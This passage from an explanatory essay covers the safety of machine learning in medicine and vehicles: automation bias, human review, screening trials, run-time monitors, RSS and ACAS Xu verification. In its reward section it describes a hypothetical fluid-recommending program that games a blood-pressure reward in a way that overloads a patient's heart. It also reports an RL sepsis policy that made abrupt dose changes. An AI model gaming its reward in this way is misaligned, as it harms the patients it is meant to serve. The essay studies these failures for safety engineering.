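Some of the first version's problems came from what Epic had trained it to predict. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explained that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as an input. A model that predicted this target perfectly would flag sepsis that doctors had already recognised, and it would learn nothing from the cases they missed.

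Developers trained the second version on a clinical definition of sepsis, which is an improvement. But the definition still requires that someone ordered antibiotics and a culture (a laboratory test for infection). If staff never suspected an infection and so ordered neither, the patient counts as not having sepsis in the data. An alert then counts as a false alarm, even if the patient had sepsis.

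An objective can also be wrong because it weighs errors badly. In the wards where 50 of 1,000 patients will deteriorate, software that never raises an alarm classifies 950 patients correctly, for an accuracy of 95 percent. The alert with 80 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity classifies 895 correctly, or 89.5 percent. A developer who maximised accuracy would therefore choose the silent software. But if a false alarm counts as one unit of harm and a missed patient as 20, the silent software scores 1,000 units and the alert scores 295.

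Reinforcement learning trains software to maximize whatever reward its developers define, so McDermid and colleagues treat defining the reward as part of setting safety requirements. If a program that recommends fluids were rewarded for raising blood pressure within an hour, it could learn to recommend volumes that overload a weak heart by the evening.

### When clinicians follow wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion* describes the experiment with the largest effects, by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a standard score for how suspicious it looked. They saw a suggested score that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80 percent to 20 percent among inexperienced radiologists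 and from 82 percent to 46 percent among very experienced ones.

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers rated most of these mammograms incorrectly. The experiment measures how people respond to wrong advice, not how often real software gives it. The readers also knew that no patient depended on their answers, which may have made them less careful than they would be in a clinic.

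Training in the limits of AI does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan, run between June and August 2025, in which 44 physicians each diagnosed six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70 percent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

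Physicians given advice with planted errors in three cases scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for those given error-free advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors affected scores only in those three cases, the average loss there was about 28 points. OpenAI has since released much stronger models, but that hardly affects the result, because the researchers wrote the errors themselves.

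The trial had no group without advice, so part of the difference may come from a lack of helpful advice rather than from harm done by bad advice. Other work suggests that bad advice itself does harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI recommendations reduced accuracy below what people achieved without recommendations.

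In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians raised their accuracy from 70.8 to 82.6 percent with the help of a language model. Physicians who were wrong adopted the model's correct answer 64 percent of the time, but those who were right gave up their answer 35 percent of the time when the model was wrong. At those rates, advice lowers overall accuracy only if the model contradicts correct physicians at least 1.8 times as often as it gives mistaken ones the right answer. Even when advice raises average accuracy, it can cause serious harm if the cases in which the model misleads people are the dangerous ones.

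Physicians were more likely to accept both correct and wrong advice when the model's answer included a supporting citation. With a citation, they adopted correct advice 77 percent of the time instead of 34 percent, but resisted wrong advice only 35 percent of the time instead of 92 percent. Questions that produced citations may have differed in other ways, so the citations may not explain the whole change. Explanations have not solved the problem of clinicians being misled by wrong advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and pictures showing the basis for the recommendation did not eliminate the effect.

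Agreement with a wrong suggestion does not prove that the suggestion caused the error. To test for this, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, also had the software generate suggestions that physicians could not see. Thirteen physicians conducted 260 consultations with simulated patients. When the software was wrong, the physician's first diagnosis matched its error in 56 percent of consultations with visible advice and 39 percent of those without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Visible advice also increased the share of consultations in which one of the physician's diagnoses was correct, from 62 to 75 percent. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the software.

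Evidence from real clinics is less alarming. In the trial *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a classifier did little better than chance at distinguishing the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not, which is evidence against wholesale copying. But the trial did not plant errors, so it does not show what the physicians would have done with dangerous advice.

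In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, warning cues raised scores by 7.6 points among physicians who received partly wrong advice.

### When silence reassures

People can also rely on software that has given no warning. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites earlier research in which incorrect prompts from computer-aided detection led readers to miss cancers they had found unaided. The marks probably drew their attention to some parts of the image and away from others. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) reports a similar explanation from Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), who reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military and traced over-reliance to how people divide limited attention.

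In the earlier example with 50 deteriorating patients, the alert leaves 865 patients unflagged, and 10 of them will deteriorate. Unflagged patients therefore have a lower risk, 1.2 percent instead of 5 percent. But those 10 are a fifth of all who deteriorate, and they lose their remaining protection if nurses check unflagged patients less often.

How far nurses' attention can drop before care gets worse depends on the alert's sensitivity. Suppose nurses catch 70 of every 100 sepsis cases in time by routine observation. The hospital then adds an alert that flags 33 of the 100, roughly the rate of Epic's first version at Michigan, and staff act on every alert. To do as well as before, the nurses must still catch 37 of the 67 cases it misses, or 55 percent. With an alert that flags 60 cases, they need to catch only 10 of the other 40, or 25 percent. A weak alert can therefore make care worse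 through a fairly small drop in vigilance, even though every true alarm it gives is useful.

### When good advice has no effect

A correct recommendation doesn't help if nobody acts on it. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians written cases and randomly assigned half of the physicians to use a language model alongside their usual resources. As *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports, the median score was 76 percent for physicians with the model and 74 percent for those without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

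The physicians therefore missed most of the benefit the model could have offered. Some may have rejected good advice, while others may have asked questions that did not lead the model to give it. Later systems have done better. *AI Consilium* cites a 2026 randomised trial in which physicians with AI advice outperformed those with conventional resources, though the trial did not show that they outperformed the AI alone.

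Ignored advice contributed to the collision of a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo aircraft over Überlingen in southern Germany on 1 July 2002. An air traffic controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Moments later, the collision-avoidance system told that crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Tupolev's crew kept following the controller, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

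Germany's Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accident Investigation (2004) listed two immediate causes: the controller noticed the conflict late, and the crew decided to keep descending. It also found that the rules on using the system were incomplete and partly contradictory. The system used fixed logic rather than ML, but the crew would have had the same problem with a learned one. They had two conflicting instructions, seconds to choose, and no clear rule about which had priority.

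### Loss of skill

People who use a tool every day may become worse at doing the task without it. This matters when the tool fails or is unavailable, and when the safety argument relies on a person to catch the tool's errors.

The best-known evidence concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and software can mark possible growths on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four centres in Poland that introduced such software. They looked only at colonoscopies that doctors performed without the software, 795 in the three months before its introduction and 648 in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent.

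Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the fall, since its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. But the study was observational, so something other than the software may have caused the fall. The total number of colonoscopies at the centres nearly doubled after the software arrived, so doctors may have been more tired or hurried. The patients in the two periods may also have differed in ways that the researchers did not record. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the software, and such a group might have shown the same decline.

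Even if the software caused the decline, three months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have searched less actively because they were used to the software pointing things out, a habit that might reverse quickly. A trial could distinguish these explanations by randomly assigning doctors to work with or without the software for several months, then testing all of them without it, immediately and again after a period of unaided practice.

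## Making a person's review of the advice effective

If a safety argument relies on a person to catch the software's errors, that person must be able to notice an error and be free to act on it. A reviewer therefore needs:

- independent information, meaning something other than the software's output to judge by, such as the scan itself
- enough time to examine it
- the competence to do the task without the software
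- the authority to refuse the advice without penalty
- a reason to look, since people stop checking carefully if they almost never find anything wrong

A job can meet some of these conditions but not others. Radiologists who screen for breast cancer have the images and years of training. But they interpret hundreds of images a week, most with no sign of cancer, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. They therefore have little time for each image and little reason to expect a tumour in it.

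### What a second look is worth

Suppose a model misses 10 percent of cancers and a radiologist working alone misses 20 percent. If their errors are independent, both miss the same 2 percent of cancers (0.1 × 0.2). But if the radiologist sees the model's "clear" result, looks less carefully, and misses 60 percent of the cancers that the model missed, both miss the same 6 percent. This is three times as many, although neither the model nor the radiologist's unaided skill has changed.

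The value of the review depends on how often the reader misses the cases that the model missed. This rate can exceed 20 percent even if the reader never sees the model's output, because a tumour that is hard for software to find may also be hard for a person to find.

The calculation also assumes that the reader accepts every correct alarm. Let *m* be the share of cancers the model misses, *d* the share of those that the reader also misses, and *q* the share of correctly flagged cancers that the reader dismisses. The share missed overall is then *md* + (1 − *m*)*q*. If *m* is 10 percent, *d* is 60 percent and *q* is 5 percent, the overall share is 10.5 percent, slightly more than the 10 percent missed by acting on every flag without review. The review may still be worthwhile because it removes false alarms, but it no longer reduces the number of missed cancers.

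### Judging before or after seeing the output

The surest way to keep a reviewer's judgement independent is to have them record it before they see the output. In ScreenTrustCAD, a study described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each mammogram and recorded their judgement without seeing the software's result. If the software's risk score was above a set threshold, the case went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This meant a "clear" result could not make the radiologists less careful, but it did not reduce the amount they had to read.

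A large Swedish trial, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), used a compromise, which Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. The software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and could also mark suspicious areas. Radiologists read the images first without the marks and then with them, but they could see the risk score from the start, so a low score could still have affected how carefully they looked. When two radiologists read the same examination, the second could see the first one's assessment, as was already normal in that region.

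Software can also give its advice after the person has reached a view. AI Consult, which the company Penda Health uses in its Kenyan clinics, checks clinicians' notes as they write them. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a clinician who thought a baby had a cold until an alert prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She listened with a stethoscope and heard a whoosh, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. The stethoscope gave her independent information, so she did not have to take the alert on trust. A single success does not show how often this happens.

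### Where to set the threshold, and who bears the errors

A lower alert threshold means fewer misses and more false alarms, and the two errors harm different people. In breast screening, a miss harms the woman whose cancer goes unnoticed, while false alarms cause healthy women anxiety and unnecessary biopsies and give radiologists extra work. A manager who sets the threshold will notice the workload every day but may never hear about a missed cancer. It is therefore safer to agree on the relative harm of each error before anyone chooses the threshold.

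The MASAI team used several thresholds, so that the amount of human attention rose with the score.

| Risk score | Approximate share of examinations | Radiologists who read it | Marks on suspicious areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 70% | One | None |
| 8 and 9 | 20% | One | Available after the first look |
| 10 | 10% | Two | Available after the first look |

The team showed no marks for low scores because too many marks could distract the readers or cause false alarms. It also told readers to recall women for further tests if their scores were in the top 1 percent, unless the finding was an obvious false positive. This instruction should lower *q* in the formula, because it makes a correct alarm harder to dismiss.

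A threshold that suits one version of the software may not suit the next. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of the product used in MASAI. The older version gave the top score to 87.1 percent of the cancers that screening had detected, and the newer one to 93.5 percent. For interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after a clear result, the share was about 45 percent with both versions, so the newer version did no better on the cancers that radiologists miss.

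Penda Health redesigned its alerts after an earlier language-model tool showed that it needed to intervene at key decisions without causing alert fatigue (Korom et al., 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*). Its current tool, AI Consult, shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a smaller concern and red for a critical one. *Kenya Study Shows AI Cut Medical Errors but Exposes Deeper Implementation Challenges*, by Sofi, reports that clinicians still disregarded more than 35 percent of critical warnings at first, and that managers had to track ignored alerts and coach staff.

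### Showing uncertainty

If software shows only "clear" or "suspicious", a reviewer cannot tell a scan just below the threshold from one that is almost certainly normal. A graded score can show where to look harder, but only if the reviewer knows what the score means. The developers of the software used in MASAI set its scale so that about a tenth of examinations would fall at each level, so a score of 9 does not mean a 90 percent chance of cancer.

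The real probabilities are very different. Radiologists in the AI-supported group found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women. If 88 percent of those cancers had the top score, in line with earlier studies, the radiologists found a cancer in about one in 18 top-scoring examinations and about one in 1,200 of the others. A radiologist who read 5,000 lower-scoring examinations in a year would find about four cancers.

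A low score is good evidence that a scan is normal, so the reader has less reason to examine it. Showing the model's uncertainty directs the reader's attention to cases where the model is unsure and away from those where it is confidently wrong. This can improve the average review and still raise *d*.

### Showing explanations

Explanations have mixed results as a safeguard. In the experiments described earlier, neither citations nor pictures reliably protected clinicians from wrong advice, but a readable rule revealed the mistake about asthma and pneumonia.

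One plausible reason for the difference is that some explanations give the reader something to check. A doctor can compare "asthma lowers the risk of death" with what they know about asthma, and can check "the heart rate is high" with a stethoscope. A highlighted patch on a scan shows which part of the image influenced the software, but not whether the software interpreted it correctly. A citation helps only if someone has time to read the cited work.

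A safety case should therefore not count an explanation as a safeguard just because users like it or say they understand it. The relevant test is to give reviewers a mixture of right and wrong advice, with and without the explanation. The explanation helps if seeing it leads reviewers to reject more of the wrong advice but not more of the right advice.

### Letting the model defer

A model can also handle the cases that are easy for it and pass the rest to a person, which researchers call deferral. In the earlier hospital example, a missed patient counts as 20 units of harm and a false alarm as one. If the model gives a patient a probability *p* of deteriorating, the expected harm is 20*p* without an alarm and 1 − *p* with one. Suppose a nurse's review counts as 0.3 units of harm on average, including the nurse's time and mistakes. Deferring then has the lowest expected harm when 20*p* and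 1 − *p* are both above 0.3, that is, when *p* is between 1.5 and 70 percent.

The range starts so low because a miss does much more harm than a false alarm. The rule needs calibrated probabilities, and it assumes that every patient's case is equally hard to review, although a case that is hard for the model may be hard for the nurse too. More elaborate methods learn from past decisions by both the model and the person, and defer to the person only when the person is likely to do better.

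A deferral rule that relies on the model's confidence will not catch mistakes the model makes with high confidence. In the earlier studies that Lång and colleagues cite, 10 to 13 percent of the cancers found by screening scored below 10. If the software had cleared those examinations by itself, it would have missed those cancers. In MASAI, the software determined only whether one radiologist or two would read an examination. Because a single reader has no colleague to catch errors, the team allowed only radiologists with more than two years' experience to read alone.

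Deferral changes the reviewer's work as well. A person who sees only the hard cases has a stronger reason to look carefully, but needs more time for each one and gets less practice at recognising what is normal. A staffing plan based on the old average time per case will allow too little time for each review.

### Practice with planted errors

Airport security staff face a similar problem, because almost every bag they see is harmless. Software at many airports inserts images of weapons into the X-ray pictures, then tells screeners that the weapons were fictitious, so that they regularly have something to find. A hospital could do the same by inserting stored scans that show a known cancer but that the model scored as low risk.

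Planted cases also let a hospital measure *d*, which is hard to do with routine audits because they include so few cancers that the model missed. A programme that screens 10,000 women may find about 60 cancers, and a model with a 10 percent miss rate would miss only six of them. With 30 planted cases, a hospital could estimate a true *d* of 60 percent to within about 18 percentage points, which is precise enough to distinguish it from the 20 percent that the reader misses when working alone.

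Planted errors have to resemble the model's real mistakes, or staff will learn to spot the wrong kind of error. Someone must also remove them before they can affect a patient's care. If there are too many, staff may start to reject good advice. The Pakistani trial described earlier does not show whether repeated practice makes people better at catching errors. Until a trial tests that, the evidence better supports using planted errors to measure how well staff catch mistakes than to train them to do so.

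### The Swedish screening trial

Testing features separately cannot show whether the whole arrangement works in practice, so the MASAI team randomly assigned 105,934 women to either AI-supported screening or the usual reading by two radiologists.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports what the screening found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds the final results on cancers that appeared later.

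| Result | With AI support | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found by screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, because screening fails to catch them and they tend to have a worse prognosis. The team had decided in advance that AI support would pass if it led to at most 20 percent more interval cancers. The observed rate was 12 percent lower with AI support, with a confidence interval from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. AI support passed, though the upper limit was close to the 20 percent margin. The result does not establish that AI support reduces interval cancers, and the team, quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2026), noted that the trial was "not powered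 to show superiority".

The rise in sensitivity needs careful interpretation because the AI group had about 65 more known cancers, although random assignment should have given both groups a similar number of tumours. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers may otherwise have been found at a later screening, and finding them early could help. Others may never have caused symptoms, in which case the women were treated unnecessarily. Chance may also explain part of the difference. Longer follow-up could help to separate these explanations, and the published results do not cover deaths from breast cancer.

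Despite these uncertainties, MASAI is strong evidence for the arrangement as a whole, since radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings without a detectable loss of safety. It is weaker evidence about how the arrangement would work in other hospitals, because one unit in Malmö did all the reading, on images from one make of machine, and 12 of its 16 radiologists each read at least 5,000 examinations a year. The trial also does not show which feature was responsible for the result, since the scores, the marks and the selective double reading were introduced together.

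### Language-model advice in Kenyan clinics

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of AI Consult at 16 Penda Health clinics between April and July 2025. Researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who treat patients after a three-year diploma, to work with or without the tool. The tool ran on GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI has since replaced with newer ones. The clinicians did not have to ask for advice, and they could ignore it.

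The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included death and unresolved symptoms. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2 percent) whose clinicians had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0 percent) whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. The raw and adjusted results probably differ in direction because the clinics contributed very unequal numbers to the two groups. One clinic, for example, had 1,088 patients in the group with the tool and 401 in the group without it. The trial therefore did not show that patients benefited, though a large effect in either direction is unlikely given its results. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told WEMU that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect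 a meaningful difference.

A panel of physicians graded the clinicians' notes from 2,000 consultations. The odds that the diagnosis was appropriate were 74 percent higher with the tool, and the odds that the treatment plan was appropriate were 71 percent higher. Since the panel graded written records, some of this gain may reflect better notes rather than better care. Antibiotic use for fever and the diagnosis of high blood pressure did not measurably change.

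The most useful evidence about human review comes from 1,000 red alerts that the panel examined. It rated 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 as neutral, and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered 716 of these responses unjustified. Even if those included the responses to all 82 neutral or unsafe alerts, the other 634 were unjustified responses to good advice.

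In this arrangement, the larger problem was that clinicians did not fully use good advice. A newer model might make fewer than 42 bad suggestions in 1,000, but that would not by itself change how clinicians respond to the other 918. Sofi reports that in an earlier Penda study, reviewers judged two deaths potentially preventable, and that in one of those cases staff had ignored several red alerts.

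Agweyu and colleagues found no serious harm caused by the tool, but they caution that the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

### Does required oversight mainly shift blame?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) surveyed 41 such policies and questioned whether they provide much protection. They depend on people being able to judge when an algorithm is wrong, but on the evidence he reviewed, people are mostly poor at this. Requiring oversight can then do harm, because it makes a faulty system look safe enough to adopt and lets the vendor and the agency blame the person who approved the output.

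Working conditions make this worse. Green observes that overseers often have a tight schedule and many cases to review (Hindi, 2025, *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*). If the schedule leaves no time to check, the organisation that set it has caused the failure, even though the reviewer's name is on the form. This matters for laws such as the EU AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

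The trials partly answer this argument, because some of the arrangements they test work. The review *Augmentation or erosion* finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, where software marks findings that a specialist can inspect directly. These specialists have independent information and long training, which many of the officials in Green's survey would not have. MASAI also had rules about who could read alone and which cases needed two readers. The Kenyan clinicians had plenty of authority to refuse advice but often used it badly.

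Still, MASAI only partly answers the objection. It compared radiologists using the software with radiologists working without it, so it shows that the software was a safe substitute for much of the second reading. It did not include a group whose scans the software alone assessed, so it could not measure how many of the software's errors the remaining reader caught. A hospital can measure this without putting anyone at risk by having readers review stored scans that the software is known to have missed, with its output visible.

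Green's own proposal is compatible with this reply. Before adopting an algorithm, agencies would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. For a clinical tool, that evidence would have to come from reviewers with the same experience, caseload and time per case as the staff who will use it. If the hospital later doubles the caseload, the evidence no longer applies, and the hospital should be responsible for the errors that reviewers then miss.

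## Checking actions automatically, and what the check needs from perception

If people have too little time to review a component's outputs, engineers can have another program do it. Checking an output is often easier than producing it. Finding a good path through traffic may take a large neural network, but a few lines of arithmetic can check that the path keeps the car far enough behind a truck. Jha and colleagues base their approach to safety on this difference, claiming that conventional software can usually guard a system's actions if it has an accurate model of the world.

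### Run-time assurance

Engineers call this arrangement run-time assurance, because the check happens while the system operates. It works in five steps:

1. The learned component proposes an action, such as a steering angle or a speed.
2. The guard, a simple program that engineers have verified, calculates where the action would take the system.
3. If the system would stay inside a safe region, the guard lets the action through.
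4. If not, a fallback takes over, such as a basic controller that slows the system and stops it.
5. The learned component gets control back once its proposals are acceptable again.

The safe region must leave enough room for the fallback to prevent a violation. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an unmanned aircraft that is safe while it stays within an assigned block of airspace. Suppose it flies towards the boundary at 20 metres per second, the guard takes half a second to react, and the fallback slows the aircraft at 4 metres per second squared. The aircraft travels 10 metres before the fallback takes over and another 50 metres before it stops, so at that speed the guard has to start reacting at least 60 metres from the boundary.

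Aviation has a particular reason to want such guards, because its software standard, DO-178C, asks developers to show that a program does what its requirements say and nothing else. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) points out that nobody can trace a neural network's parameters back to a requirement. A guard should keep any unintended behavior in the network from affecting safety. ASTM F3269-17, a standard for unmanned aircraft, describes this kind of design.

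Cofer's team at Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment maker, demonstrated automatic checking on an aircraft that steers itself along runways and taxiways. A network uses camera images to estimate where the centreline is. Three conventional monitors estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline using satellite positioning, a program that looks for the painted line, and measured accelerations. A selector uses whichever estimate has the highest confidence, and another program then commands the aircraft to keep its normal speed, slow down or stop. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to recover, which avoids needless stops on a runway.

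The team tested the design with two deliberately bad networks. It trained one only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, and trained the other only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. The monitors intervened in both cases. These demonstrations show that the mechanism can work, but not how often it would fail. Cofer also asks whether engineers can always build a monitor and a fallback that are easier to verify than the network. They can on a runway, because the centreline doesn't move and its position is in a database, but no database holds the position of a pedestrian.

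### A safe following distance

Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance technology, developed the best-known rule of this kind for cars, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) describes the model, which requires that the car never cause a crash, as long as other road users behave within reasonable limits. It does not require that the car never be hit, because a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot guarantee that. RSS turns five common-sense rules into mathematics, including "do not hit someone from behind" and "be careful of areas with limited visibility".

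To follow another car safely, a car must keep enough distance for the worst case. In that case the car in front suddenly brakes as hard as the model assumes it can. The car behind speeds up throughout its response time and then brakes only moderately. The minimum safe distance is

*d* = *v*₁*t* + ½*at*² + (*v*₁ + *at*)²/(2*b*) − *v*₂²/(2*B*)

or zero if the result is negative. Here *v*₁ is the speed of the car behind and *v*₂ the speed of the car in front. The car behind has a response time *t*, accelerates by at most *a* during that time, and then brakes by at least *b*. The car in front brakes by at most *B*.

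Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these limits, so the values here are only illustrative. Suppose both cars travel at 25 metres per second (90 km/h), the response time is half a second, *a* is 2 metres per second squared, *b* is 4 and *B* is 8. The safe distance is then 12.5 + 0.25 + 84.5 − 39.1, or about 58 metres.

Under RSS, a gap below 58 metres is dangerous and the car must respond. For the first half second, it may not accelerate by more than 2 metres per second squared. After that, it must brake by at least 4 metres per second squared until the gap is safe again. The proof that this prevents a rear-end crash works by induction. The car starts from a safe gap, every dangerous period begins at the edge of the safe distance, and the response ends that period without a collision. With several vehicles nearby, the software calculates a limit for each one and applies the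 strictest. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses KeYmaera X, a program that checks mathematical proofs about moving systems, to confirm the result for travel along a lane.

The guarantee holds only if its assumptions do. If the car in front brakes at 10 metres per second squared instead of the assumed 8, the safe distance is 66 metres, and a car following at 58 metres could hit it. Engineers could assume that the car in front might stop instantly, but the following car would then have to stay 97 metres behind, which would disrupt normal traffic. The proof covers only braking up to the assumed limit, so Jha and colleagues overstate it when they describe RSS as preventing the car from causing an accident "no matter what other vehicles do".

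The formula also needs accurate speeds and positions. Suppose the car in front is travelling at 20 metres per second, but perception reports 25. The safe distance is 72 metres, but the guard accepts 58. In the worst case the formula allows for, the car behind would hit the car in front at about 38 km/h. If perception misses the car in front, the guard has no gap to check.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues plan for such errors by having at least two independent subsystems detect every object. They argue that this design would make about 100,000 hours of recorded driving enough to validate sensing for a target of one fatality per billion hours. This estimate depends on the subsystems failing independently. In *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) advise engineers not to assume such independence. The mathematics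 of RSS can therefore be sound while the hardest part of the safety argument remains in perception.

### What the proofs about ACAS Xu left out

Engineers can also try to prove that the learned component itself is safe. The standard test case is an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that advises which way to turn. The prototype replaced a very large table with 45 small neural networks. Each network receives the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its relative heading and both speeds. It scores five options: no turn needed, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

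Each network contains 300 units called ReLUs, according to *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017). A ReLU is on if its input is positive, and it then outputs that input unchanged. Otherwise it is off and outputs zero. Once we know which units are on, the network reduces to linear equations, which are easy to analyse. But 300 units can be on or off in 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a 91-digit number, so no computer can try them all.

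*Reluplex* (2017) introduced an algorithm that avoids most of this work. The algorithm first looks for a solution to the linear equations alone, ignoring the on-off rules. It then repairs the units whose values break the rules, and splits the problem into "on" and "off" cases only where the repair fails. If it finds no input that violates a property, the property holds for every input in the stated range, which no number of tests could establish. For many of the networks, it proved that the network will not advise that no turn is needed if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

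However, such a proof covers only one piece of advice at one moment. A network proven to always advise a turn in that situation could still advise one that is too weak or too late. Avoiding a collision depends on the whole loop, in which each turn changes the aircraft's position and the new position becomes the network's next input.

*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) analyses that loop. The method works backwards from collisions to check whether a safe starting position could lead to one. It assumes that the sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows the advice at once, and the other aircraft flies straight. Even under these favourable assumptions, the analysis found encounters that end in a collision. In one recorded sequence, the networks keep advising a weak right turn while the separation shrinks from about 4,200 feet to 2,500, and advise a strong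 one only at about 2,300. The analysis covered the early prototype's networks, not later versions of ACAS Xu.

Proofs also become harder as networks grow. Reluplex could handle networks about ten times larger than earlier methods, but *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains that the number of cases to check can still grow exponentially. Researchers continue to extend the method. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), for example, extends it to the convolutional networks that process images.

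It is also unclear what to prove about an image network, since nobody can write down a rule for which images contain a pedestrian. Bloomfield and colleagues suspect that some vision algorithms cannot be verified against the properties that matter for a vehicle's safety, whereas engineers can in principle write such properties for planning. This supports Jha and colleagues' view that decisions are easier to check than perception.

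### A sepsis policy that changed doses abruptly

Engineers can sometimes train a dangerous action out of a component instead of relying on a guard to block it. Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021) did this in *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, with a program trained by reinforcement learning on hospital records to recommend treatment for sepsis. For each patient, the program chooses one of five levels of intravenous fluid and one of five levels of vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure.

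Before changing anything, two safety engineers, an intensive care consultant and two ML engineers analysed the treatment workflow. For each step, they asked what could happen if someone omitted it, did it late or wrongly, or did something unintended. They identified a sudden change in vasopressor dose as one hazard. The body clears the most common of these drugs within minutes, so a sharp drop in dose can make blood pressure collapse. A sharp rise can disturb the heart's rhythm.

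The program's reward depended on survival and on measures of organ failure and poor circulation. Nothing in it discouraged abrupt changes in dose. Jia and colleagues counted the patients whose dose would jump by more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute in a single step.

| Who chose the dose | Patients with a large jump, out of 2,160 |
|---|---|
| Doctors, according to the records | 60 (3%) |
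| The original program | 756 (35%) |
| The redesigned program | 170 (8%) |

The redesigned program receives the change from the previous dose as an input, so it can take that change into account when it learns. Training also adds a penalty of *λ* × max(|change| − 0.75, 0), where *λ* sets the penalty's weight. The penalty is zero for changes of up to 0.75 in either direction and grows with the size of larger ones.

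Jia and colleagues had required that sudden changes be close to doctors' practice, and they consider this requirement met, although the redesigned program's rate is still nearly three times the doctors' rate. The measure is also coarse, because the typical doses at the five levels are 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786, and only a jump between the lowest and highest exceeds 0.75. A jump from 0.04 to 0.786 is a change of 0.746 and counts as acceptable, though it would hardly be safer for the patient. The comparison uses old records, and no patient received the program's doses, so it does not show whether patients would do better. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, later analysed the safety of a related program, the AI Clinician. That project also applied the AMLAS process, according to the University of York's *Rewards and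 reprimands*.

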